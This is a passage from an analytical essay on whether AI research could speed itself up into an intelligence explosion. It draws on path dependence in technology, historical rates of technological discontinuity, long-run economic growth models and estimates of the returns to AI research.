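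The rebuttal seriously weakens the claim that typists got the wrong keyboard, but it does much less to weaken the claim that a small early lead decided which keyboard they got. If several layouts were about equally good, QWERTY won partly by accident, and its victory did typists very little harm. Similarly, an accidental route in AI is a reason to expect slow progress only if it is worse than the other routes or a dead end.

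### How neural networks lost and then won

AI research may also have taken a wrong turn. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network that learned from examples. Its main rival was symbolic AI, in which programmers wrote down facts and rules for a machine to reason with. Two leaders of the symbolic camp, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, published a book in 1969 proving that a perceptron can't do certain simple tasks. For example, it can't output yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. A perceptron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold, so if either input alone is enough to pass it, both together will too.

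A network with an extra layer can do this task, but in the usual story the proof stopped research on neural networks for more than a decade. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran disputed this in *Social Studies of Science* in 1996. He argued that researchers read the proof in different ways, much as cyclists had disagreed about the high-wheeled bicycle. The view that the approach had to be abandoned became official because symbolic AI had become an institution with money and authority to distribute. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the official history. A 2020 essay in Triple Ampersand was still tracing the older version in commentary on AI.

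*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reports that in 1963 the American military's research agency, now called DARPA, gave MIT $2.2 million, much of which went to Minsky. For the next three decades, similar sums went every year to a few elite groups, with few conditions. Edward Feigenbaum, who built some of the best-known symbolic systems, recalled that outsiders saw the students of Minsky and a few other leaders as an "in" group.

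But more generous funding might not have made neural networks succeed sooner. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a LessWrong post, argues that the networks could hardly have worked 20 years earlier, because circuits with so many parallel connections would have needed more silicon than anyone could afford.

Sara Hooker, then at Google, generalised from such cases in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available machines and software, and not because it is better than its rivals. Most parts of a modern neural network existed by 1989. But training one consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and the ordinary processors of the time worked through instructions one by one and fetched data through a single channel. Graphics chips, developed for video games and films, can do many simple calculations at once.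 In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two cores and four graphics chips.

The available software also happened to favor symbolic AI. Until the mid-1990s, AI students had to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages that handled logical rules well but neural networks badly.

Hooker expected the lottery to get more unequal. Designing a new chip cost $30–80 million and took two or three years, so manufacturers built for methods that already had paying users. Her example of a possible loser is the capsule network, a design meant to recognise objects even when they are rotated. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for mainstream neural networks. A researcher who tried it on those chips could easily conclude that the idea was bad when the problem was the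 hardware.

She doubted that companies could keep making neural networks bigger, though she didn't predict that the networks would fail. She pointed to shrinking gains and the $12 million cost of training GPT-3, and compared the effort to building "a ladder to the moon". Companies have since spent far more on much larger networks of the same family, which now prove theorems and write software, so her doubts about size look too pessimistic so far. The lottery's effect is probably stronger now than when she wrote. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers may hold back text diffusion, a rival way of generating text, though concentrating on what the hardware does well can also speed up progress. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful, because researchers can influence chip design by writing programs for new kinds of chip before those chips are widely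 available.

### One crop

Hardware explains why neural networks became practical, but not why nearly all researchers then abandoned other approaches. Koch and Peterson attribute this to how the field measures success. They interviewed 45 people, from DARPA managers to staff at today's AI companies, and traced the change to the 1980s, when symbolic AI had disappointed its funders and money was running out.

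In 1985 a DARPA manager named Allen Sears proposed paying for results that anybody could check. Teams would compete to transcribe the same unseen recordings, and the most accurate program would win the grant. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program narrowly beat a rule-based one. With five more teams the next year, it won easily. Contests of this kind, called benchmarks, spread from speech to language and vision. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) agrees that DARPA's money and authority made them the norm and helped to move the field from symbolic AI to machine learning. (This was no random queue of buyers, since one funder had the power to set the rules for everybody.)

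Several kinds of machine learning then flourished side by side for about two decades. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image recognition contest, with an error rate over 10% lower than any competitor's. Its design was nearly the same as a 1989 network's, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters instead of 10,000, and it ran on graphics chips. Koch and Peterson counted keywords in 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. The number of papers on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) rose sharply from 2013. They write that the other methods "effectively faded away", although the number of papers on them stayed roughly level while the field grew.

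When researchers need a record score to get published, the safest plan is to make small changes to whatever holds the record. Making a neural network bigger reliably raised its score, and the companies with the most data and computers had a strong incentive to keep doing so. Other goals, such as models that people can understand or that learn from little data, received less attention. "From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture" calls the result an epistemic monoculture, after farms that grow a single crop.

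Koch and Peterson credit the monoculture with an unprecedented acceleration of the field, because researchers who have a benchmark score to improve don't have to wait for theory or peer review. A later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes "breakneck progress". Andrew Gordon Wilson, a researcher interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), thinks that without ImageNet and similar benchmarks, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, or might still not have accepted it.

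*From inference to prediction* (2026) found that deep learning has grown faster than scientific output as a whole since 2015, in all four broad domains the paper covers. Criticism of how the field judges work has also continued. *Position* (2026) argues that machine learning should judge work by its ideas instead of by small gains on leaderboards.

One forecast in Koch and Peterson's paper has held up less well. François Chollet, a prominent deep learning engineer, told them that the field had seen diminishing returns for years. By his estimate, raising spending on a training run from $1 million to $100 million had made models perhaps twice as good, and researchers would look for new directions once the approach stalled. But the share of Anthropic's research work that AI systems do with little supervision rose steeply during 2026, which suggests the approach hasn't stalled yet, though Chollet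 could still be right about a later stage.

### A faster road or a dead end

In Arthur's queue, a monoculture can leave buyers better off than an even split, as long as the chosen technology keeps improving. Suppose 100 buyers have split evenly between A and B, so that each technology has gained 50 units. The next buyer gets those 50 units plus 5 for choosing the technology they prefer. If all 100 had bought A, even a buyer who prefers B would get 100 units from A.

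Now suppose A stops improving at 40. Everyone would have been better off with the even split, but B has no users and is worth only 5 to the person who likes it best. So nobody switches alone, although everyone would eventually gain by switching together.

Most of the money, talent and chips in AI research have gone into large neural networks, which has almost certainly made them improve faster. If they can learn to do AI research before they level off, path dependence brings an intelligence explosion closer. If they level off just short of that, the field could be left with chips, software and a generation of researchers suited to the wrong method. By Hooker's count, neural networks gained recognition about three decades after most of their components existed. A similar delay would make every forecast of an explosion in the next few years wrong, though one could still come afterwards.

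A forecaster can reply that several routes probably lead to the same capabilities, so blocking one would only divert researchers to another. Simultaneous invention gives this some support, and one researcher in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* expects the field to find other architectures that improve with size as transformers do. The field has also changed direction quickly before. Statistical speech recognition beat rule-based systems in two contests, and deep learning took off within about a year of AlexNet. Both changes were quick because benchmark scores were hard to dispute. Relying on benchmarks therefore narrows the field but also makes it hard to ignore a new method that is clearly better.

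This doesn't help a new technology that would be better only after ten years of work and a new kind of chip, as neural networks were in 1990. But a large AI company could pay for much of that work itself if it believed in the alternative, whereas each of Arthur's buyers can add only a single unit. AI systems that write good software might also make neglected ideas easier to try, though how much this would help depends on the returns to research.

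Rival companies have all built very capable models, but this is poor evidence that there are several routes to such models, because theirs belong to the same family and run on similar chips. A better test would be to train very different designs at several sizes, with equally careful programming, and compare how fast each improves. Each design would need the same number of calculations rather than the same budget, since existing chips make transformers, the dominant design, cheaper to run. If different designs improved at similar rates, the choice of route would matter little to the forecast. If only transformers kept improving, the forecast would depend on them alone, and a simultaneous slowdown at every company would count much more heavily against it.

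Small versions of this test are affordable, but a design's small-scale results may not predict how well it works at full size. A full-size test would cost about as much as training a commercial model, and the companies that could pay for it have the least reason to, because enlarging their existing models is the safer investment.

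## What history shows about sudden change

Until someone funds such a test, both sides have to argue from the record of other technologies. Heilbroner thought this record contained no sudden leaps, and many people who doubt an intelligence explosion agree with him. Kurzweil saw one long acceleration in it. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of what to measure.

### A grandmother's century

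In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) denied that technology had been speeding up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, antibiotics and the computer. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% during her life. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had mainly seen computers get faster. He counted only the contraceptive pill as a similarly important change, and thought little had come of the moon landings.

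People who believe in acceleration often point to a chart of economic output that barely rises until about 1750 and then rises steeply. Nordmann replied that capitalism had spread since 1750, and that new markets and a finer division of labour can raise output without new technology. He also disliked the way people extend a trend without asking what it leaves out. In 2002 people could send a computer two bits a minute by thought alone, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann pointed out that users had to concentrate very hard to send each bit, which a count of bits doesn't record.

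*What Singularity?*, a reply from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, accepts much of this, including that a middle-class family of the 1950s was already about as comfortable as its successors. It blames opposition to technology for the slow improvement since then. Campaigners find it easiest to attack things that reach consumers or sound frightening, such as nuclear power, whereas computing met little resistance and advanced quickly. Meanwhile, science kept producing knowledge that went unused, which the reply argues a more adventurous culture could turn into huge advances "almost overnight".

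One of its examples of recent science, a workable theory of quantum electrodynamics, dates from the late 1940s, before Nordmann was born. But the idea of unused knowledge is interesting because it allows for sudden change without smooth acceleration beforehand.

Readers who commented on Nordmann's article listed dozens of changes he had left out, including container shipping, satellite navigation and dental implants. One noticed that the illustration showed a very large light bulb and a very small personal computer, but there is no agreed way to compare the importance of inventions such as antibiotics and search engines. The closest measure economists have is productivity. Fisher and Severini cite research showing that productivity growth has slowed in most industrialised countries over the past several decades, which favours Nordmann's view.

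Another reader objected that a history of acceleration would only be supporting evidence for a singularity, and that the real question is whether anyone can build an AI that improves itself. This seems right. Nordmann's example of his grandmother is a problem for Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, but not for Good's argument.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, the group that collected cases of restraint, has tried to count sudden changes instead of relying on such impressions. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) looks for discontinuities, meaning jumps in a measure of performance far above its earlier trend. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty on their website and searching online images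 for graphs with abrupt rises. They then looked for measures with enough historical data, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of ships to the strength of chess programs.

The researchers measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a machine's performance has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 100 minus 5, or 95 years. They measured jumps in exponential trends the same way. If something had doubled every ten years and then rose eightfold in five, it would have made 30 years of progress in five, a jump of 25 years.

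They called a jump large if it came to at least 100 years. They called it robust if, in a researcher's judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a definite break. Of 88 jumps of ten years or more, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14 jumps, which appeared in 12 of the 38 trends. Six of the ten events were:

| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
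|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ship | About 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
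| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature for conducting without resistance | 140 |

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of sudden technological change. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, and the American government spent about $23 billion in 2018 money on building the bomb. So technology can advance suddenly, but the choice of measure matters, because nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for the same explosive power.

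Before 1858, the fastest ships took over a week to carry a message from New York to London. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, completed that year, took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month, and eight years passed before another one worked.

The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. Its owners never filled its holds, it lost money for years, and apparently about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. The size of its jump depends heavily on the curve fitted to earlier ships. The Royal Navy's largest warships had been growing along something like a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

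### Where jumps come from

Some of the jumps resulted from gradual improvements. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liners in 1909, but it could cover only hundreds of feet. Planes then improved in speed and range. When they could finally fly the 1,600 miles or so across the Atlantic, the top crossing speed jumped because it reflected all the earlier gains in speed at once. Missiles followed the same pattern, since a rocket that coasts most of the way across an ocean has to be very fast to reach the other side. Grace thinks that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted the missile's jump.

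AI research may contain a threshold of this kind. A system that makes a serious mistake every hour needs constant supervision, however fast it works. If its mistakes become rare enough for people to leave it alone, its speed and the ease of copying it suddenly matter, even if its reliability has improved smoothly. This could explain the steep rise in the share of Anthropic's research work done with little supervision.

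Jumps were most common in features that are useful but not the main point of a product, such as the length of a bridge or the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind had 4.6 jumps of ten years or more on average, and the other 22 had 0.7. People can push a single feature a long way if they are willing to sacrifice others. In the First World War, for example, the German army built a gun that fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile. The gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city and was meant to frighten Parisians. A sudden rise in one benchmark score deserves some suspicion for the same reason.

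The researchers found no jump of even ten years in either of the two AI trends they examined. The ratings of the best chess programs rose very smoothly between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend, yet most of the field took up deep learning soon afterwards. A modest gain in performance can therefore abruptly change what AI researchers do, and this method would miss that change.

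### What base rate follows

Averaged across trends, AI Impacts puts the chance of a large, robust jump at about 0.1% per trend per year. Pooling the years from all the trends gives about 0.02%, but that figure includes thousands of years with poor data. Over a decade, the chance for a given trend is about 1% or 0.2%, respectively. Both rates are probably too high for an ordinary trend because the researchers went looking for jumps, though they may also have missed some in trends they examined only briefly.

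Another survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that about a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would leave four in 50.

A low rate for one trend doesn't make jumps rare in general. If each of 100 unrelated trends has a 1% chance of a large jump per decade, the chance of at least one such jump in a decade is about 63%. So the record is good evidence against a forecast that one particular ability will make a century's worth of progress in the next few years, but much weaker evidence against a large jump somewhere in technology.

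Current forecasts of an intelligence explosion also don't predict a jump in AI Impacts' sense. If the pace of AI progress rose tenfold over 18 months, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, and grew at a constant monthly rate, those months would contain just under six years of progress at the old pace. That would put AI about four and a half years ahead of its trend, short of the ten years that the study requires for even its smallest jump. After another year at the new pace, AI would be more than 13 years ahead. But if progress were measured every three months, no single step would reach ten years, so the study's method could find no discontinuity.

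Sharp changes in the rate of progress are a better comparison, and they were fairly common. Grace counted them in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change came with a jump. The brightest artificial light improved by about half a percent a year until the 1940s, then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years. After the invention of printing, the doubling time for the number of books produced in western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. Grace describes her count as a quick observation that needs checking, and the 38 trends are still a biased sample. But a critic who accepts this study's evidence that large jumps are rare should also accept its evidence that rates of progress often change.

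A sudden advance can also be followed by a long period without progress. Over seven thousand years, the height of the world's tallest structure rose only from five metres to thirteen. Then the Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, reaching 146.5 metres, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

### From hunting to industry

Economic growth seems to offer evidence of changes in pace on a larger scale. The doubling times at the start of Bostrom's book come from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). Hanson used estimates of world output going back two million years, most of which the economic historian Brad De Long had derived from population figures. He divided this history into three modes of growth (hunting, farming and industry), each with its own steady rate.

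When an old growth mode with output *x* and a new one with output *y* coexist, Hanson combines their output as (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*). If *a* is 1, the two outputs add up. A larger *a* makes the switch to the faster mode sharper, and an *a* close to zero makes it very gradual. He estimates *a* at 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry he estimates 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories. The model's average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which implies that world output would have become infinite in 2004.

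Farming doubled output about 246 times as fast as hunting had, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these numbers gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode of growth. (In the abstract of another version of Hanson's paper, the estimate is days.) Hanson imagined a new mode that first became noticeable in 2041. By 2047, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

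That is a very exact forecast to make from two cases. Hanson adds a third by comparing early hunters with the growth of animal brains, but brain size isn't economic output. He also tested his model by fitting it only to data from before 1900. It predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, but output actually grew 37-fold. The prediction was too low mostly because it had industry taking over decades too late. As recently as 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cited Hanson's work to support the possibility of explosive growth.

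### A curve that reaches infinity

Others have fitted a single accelerating curve to all of history. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* that if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They chose the exact day as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. That date has passed, and the world's population is a little over eight billion.

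The best modern attempt is Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a study of world output since 10,000 BCE for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. In its model, the growth rate *g* depends on output *Y*, so that *g* = *sY*ᴮ. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is greater than zero, growth is hyperbolic, and output becomes infinite on a definite date. Roodman added random shocks to allow for events like the Black Death and ran 10,000 simulated futures from 2019. The median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years.

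Roodman doesn't think output will become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable, and in one simulation where the economy could use up natural resources, the explosion turned into a collapse. But he argues that the curve has a sound economic basis. For example, an economy might have one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produce one unit of output. If it invests enough to double all four, output rises to 4, because doubling the first three doubles output and doubling technology doubles it again. With four times as much to invest, it can raise each input from 2 to 6, and tripling all four multiplies output by nine, to 36. In the next round output would be 1,764. Standard models avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate however rich the society is.

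Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data available at various dates and checking whether it predicted what came next. It did badly at the most important point, since output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations based on earlier data. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, but since 1990 it has been lower than the model predicted. His curve gives output of $500 trillion ten years before the date when output becomes infinite, and $30.7 quadrillion one year before it. A curve through those two points would have been growing by about 6.4% a year in 2019. Actual output had doubled since 2000, which is growth of about 3.7% a year.

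### Guesses about the ancient world

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel, who researches the long-term effects of AI, raised a more basic objection, that growth may not always have sped up as the economy grew. The view that it has owes much to the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to population for a million years, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains. Garfinkel concluded that Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE came from one speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted a curve to the population figures up to 1700, he couldn't rule out plain exponential growth. He thinks the industrial revolution may have been a single shift to a new pattern of growth, with no long acceleration before it.

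The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the accelerating curve in the discussion below Garfinkel's post, and one of his calculations shows how much depends on ancient population estimates. If population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate would mean 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. Nobody believes that, so growth must have been slower before the year 1. But if population only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, the same reasoning gives roughly a hundredfold increase, which is quite possible, and the early acceleration disappears. Christiano accepted that estimates for Roman times could easily be wrong by that much.

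He still preferred the accelerating curve because it is simpler than three separate modes and, he thought, fits better after 1500, when the data improve and growth clearly speeds up. Garfinkel answered that a change of regime lasting a few centuries would look much the same. Farming societies depended on plants and muscles for energy and did almost no organised research, so industrial societies may well have grown differently. He mentioned the economic historian Robert Allen's explanation that trade made English wages unusually high while coal was unusually cheap, so labour-saving machines were worth inventing. This is fairly close to Nordmann's view that the rise after 1750 had economic causes. Garfinkel ended by calling the two interpretations "at least comparably plausible", which seems fair.

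Newer work on population supports a break, though it depends on similar ancient estimates. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) needed separate curves for the years before and after about 1693. Growth becomes four times as fast where the curves meet, which he attributes to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. The second curve is a near-hyperbola that goes to infinity in 2030. Yakovenko says population followed it until 2000, but that date looks too late, because his formula gives about 8.5 billion people for 2000 and the actual population was just over six billion. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) finds that the 1960 doomsday curve describes about 290 years of growth well but has failed for the last six decades.

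The population curve seems to have begun to fail soon after von Foerster and his colleagues published it. Population growth had been accelerating for nearly three centuries, and it stopped accelerating because people chose to have fewer children, which no one could have predicted from the earlier figures.

### Years or doublings

If the industrial revolution was a separate event, people who predict an explosion can still cite it as a precedent, though not as part of a smooth trend. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that a new mode of growth might appear again, since one has before. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* adds that, on this view, growth may stay slower than an accelerating curve would predict until a much faster mode replaces the present one. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic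 growth* argues that even someone who trusts none of the models should give explosive growth some probability, because the pace of growth has changed before.

The probability of another change in growth regime depends on how one counts. The two changes to farming and industry came within about 12,000 years, which suggests a chance of less than 2% for any given century. But a large economy does more in a century than a small one, so it may be better to count doublings of output. In Hanson's model, hunting lasted for 8.9 doublings and farming for 7.6. Industry had already lasted for more than 9.2 by 2000, and output has doubled again since. By that count the next change is overdue, and Hanson's calculation put it in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting doublings in the same model gives 2067 or 2075. Two past cases can't show which count is right, so forecasters can't use economic history to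 predict the date of an intelligence explosion.

Because large jumps are rare, critics can reasonably ask anyone who expects a particular ability to leap decades ahead overnight for a special cause comparable to nuclear fission. But they can't assume that AI will keep improving at its present rate. Rates changed sharply in more than a third of the trends that AI Impacts studied, and an economist who extended the growth of 1700 would have missed the industrial revolution. That revolution shows that a lasting change of pace is possible, but since the steam engine did not design its own successor, it doesn't show whether AI research will produce another.

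## Whether AI research can speed itself up

Forecasters respond to all of these historical comparisons that their prediction rests on a cause, the research loop, and not on a trend in past figures, so it doesn't matter whether ships or pyramids ever improved that way. This reply avoids many of the historians' objections, but it requires forecasters to show that the loop would speed up instead of petering out. That depends on quantities that people have only begun to measure.

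### The loop as an equation

Let *S* be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a given set of chips can do. Let *I* be the research input, meaning the amount of work that goes into improving the software. A simple model gives the percentage growth rate of *S* as

*g* = *k* × *I*ᵃ ÷ *S*ᵇ

where *k* is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how much extra research helps, and *b* measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. While people do the research, *I* grows only if companies hire more of them. When AI systems do it, better software supplies more or better researchers on the same chips, so the simplest assumption is that *I* rises in proportion to *S*. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*ᵃ⁻ᵇ, and growth accelerates if *a* is larger than *b*.

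Forecasters usually state this condition in terms of the returns to research, *r* = *a*/*b*, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The loop accelerates if *r* is above 1. Suppose *b* is 1 and the first doubling takes a year. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 of the time of the one before. If *r* is 0.8, each takes 1.15 times as long. After ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, the difference is large:

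| *r* | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 year | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1 year | 3.5 years | 20 years |

In the last row, machines do all the research and progress still slows down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that Good was therefore wrong to write that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

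In the first row, even infinitely many doublings take only 7.7 years in total, so on paper the software becomes infinitely good at that point. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* objects that such growth is harder to get than economic models suggest, because the time per round of the loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. If every doubling took at least six months, perhaps because training runs are slow, software with an *r* of 1.2 would reach that limit after five doublings, when it was 32 times better, and would then keep doubling every six months. A one-month limit would take effect only once the software was about 260,000 times better. Any minimum doubling time rules out infinite improvement by a fixed date, but the size of the explosion depends on how long the minimum is.

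An *r* below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress either. If automation made research ten times faster all at once and *r* was 0.8, the ten doublings would take about two years instead of 20. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the speed of progress from whether it is self-sustaining by using a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. If the number is 0.8, a 1% improvement in one generation of AI causes a further 0.8% in the next, then 0.64% and so on, until the effect dies out at a total of 5%. If the number is above 1, each effect is larger than the last and the total has no such limit. In the paper's simplest model, more productive research speeds everything up without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress doesn't prove that the improvement is self-sustaining.

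### Ideas that get harder to find

In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published the best-known evidence that improvements get harder to make. They compared growth with the research effort behind it and found that research productivity in the American economy halves about every 13 years. Chip makers needed 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971 to keep up with Moore's law.

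The fall in research productivity, which people who doubt an explosion often cite, shows only that *b* is above zero. The loop dies away only if *b* is larger than *a*. If *a* is 1, the semiconductor figures give an *r* of about 5, because the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in those years while research effort doubled just over four times. For the whole economy, *r* is much lower. If productivity grew by 1.5% a year, it took 46 years to double, and research productivity halved about three and a half times in that period, which puts *r* a little below 0.3.

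Chips had an *r* far above 1, but progress in chips didn't become explosive because faster chips did little of the research. Companies had to keep hiring people and building laboratories. AI software might resemble chips or the wider economy, and only measurement can show which.

### Chalmers and Thorstad

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. If a machine that is 10% more intelligent can design a successor that is 10% more intelligent than itself, 25 such steps produce a machine more than ten times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers thought the real gains would probably be larger. He noted that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average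 person designed nothing important. In terms of the equation, Chalmers assumed that the difficulty of making further improvements never grows faster than the ability to make them.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) gives five reasons to doubt this. The first is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He has in mind predictions such as an example of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. It is fair to demand strong evidence for such claims, but a forecast that a few years of progress will happen in one requires less.

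Thorstad next compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problems rather than in who works on them. That seems right, but the rate of discovery can still rise if the number of researchers grows faster than discoveries get harder to make, and in the loop each discovery makes it possible to run more AI researchers.

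Thorstad's strongest objection, and the one forecasters have since worked on most, is that a single bottleneck is enough to hold back the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. If the steps that take nine-tenths of a process's time became instantaneous and the rest couldn't speed up at all, the whole process would get only ten times faster.

His fourth reason is physical. The transistors in the best chips are about ten times as wide as an atom, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and circuits overheat if they draw too much power. These limits matter a great deal for a loop that depends on better chips. A loop that improves software on existing chips avoids most of them for a while. It must also end somewhere, but as with S-curves in general, knowing that a ceiling exists isn't enough to work out how near it is.

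Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

Some of this depends on the choice of scale. In the rating system for chess, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A rating that rises in a straight line therefore describes odds that rise exponentially. But the objection does identify a weak assumption in the equation, that research input rises in proportion to software. If doubling *S* multiplies input by only about 1.4, the square root of 2, then *r* has to be above 2, rather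 than 1, for growth to accelerate.

Thorstad answers the example of Turing in two ways. First, it is a single case from the earliest days of computing, before anybody had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that large gains will continue through many generations. Second, it confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer than he was without being able to design a computer. Both points are good, and together they show that the proportionality thesis can't serve as a proof. But a forecaster doesn't need the thesis to hold always, only for the loop to accelerate long enough to matter, starting from roughly where AI research is now. Neither Turing's example nor the history of drug approvals is much evidence about whether it will.

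### Estimates of the loop's strength

Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research institute Forethought have tried to answer this question with data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which Davidson wrote with Daniel Eth, compares the speed of software progress in several areas of computing with the growth in research effort, measured roughly by the number of human researchers. Software has probably progressed faster than effort has grown, which puts *r* above 1. In a later calculation, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for *r*, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If *b* is 1, each doubling would take about one and a half times as long as the last when *r* is 0.4, and about a sixth as long when *r* is 3.6.

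The range is wide because researchers disagree about the raw numbers. Cunningham and colleagues collected the published estimates. Some researchers think the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, and others think it falls by a factor of ten. One study finds a factor of only 2.5 for the first stage of training in the largest models. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year.

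Dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of effort gives *r*. If software improves threefold a year while effort grows 2.5-fold, *r* is 1.2. Tenfold software progress would raise it to 2.5. But if software improves 2.5-fold a year and effort grows as fast as the stock of chips, *r* is below 0.8 and the feedback loop dies out. All three results use published estimates. The higher two are open to doubt because much past progress in software depended on having ever more chips to try it on. That progress may therefore overstate what researchers could achieve if the supply of chips stopped growing.

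Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate how much AI now helps. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles by combining many benchmarks into one score. By their calculation, the feedback loop between AI and AI research sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate from reports by AI companies' engineers that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a factor of 2.4 and 15% to a factor of 4. The loop therefore fell short of sustaining itself, but they think it is getting stronger and don't rule out that it will soon pass the threshold. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems and employs two of the paper's authors, calls the calculation "very loose" in a note about the paper.

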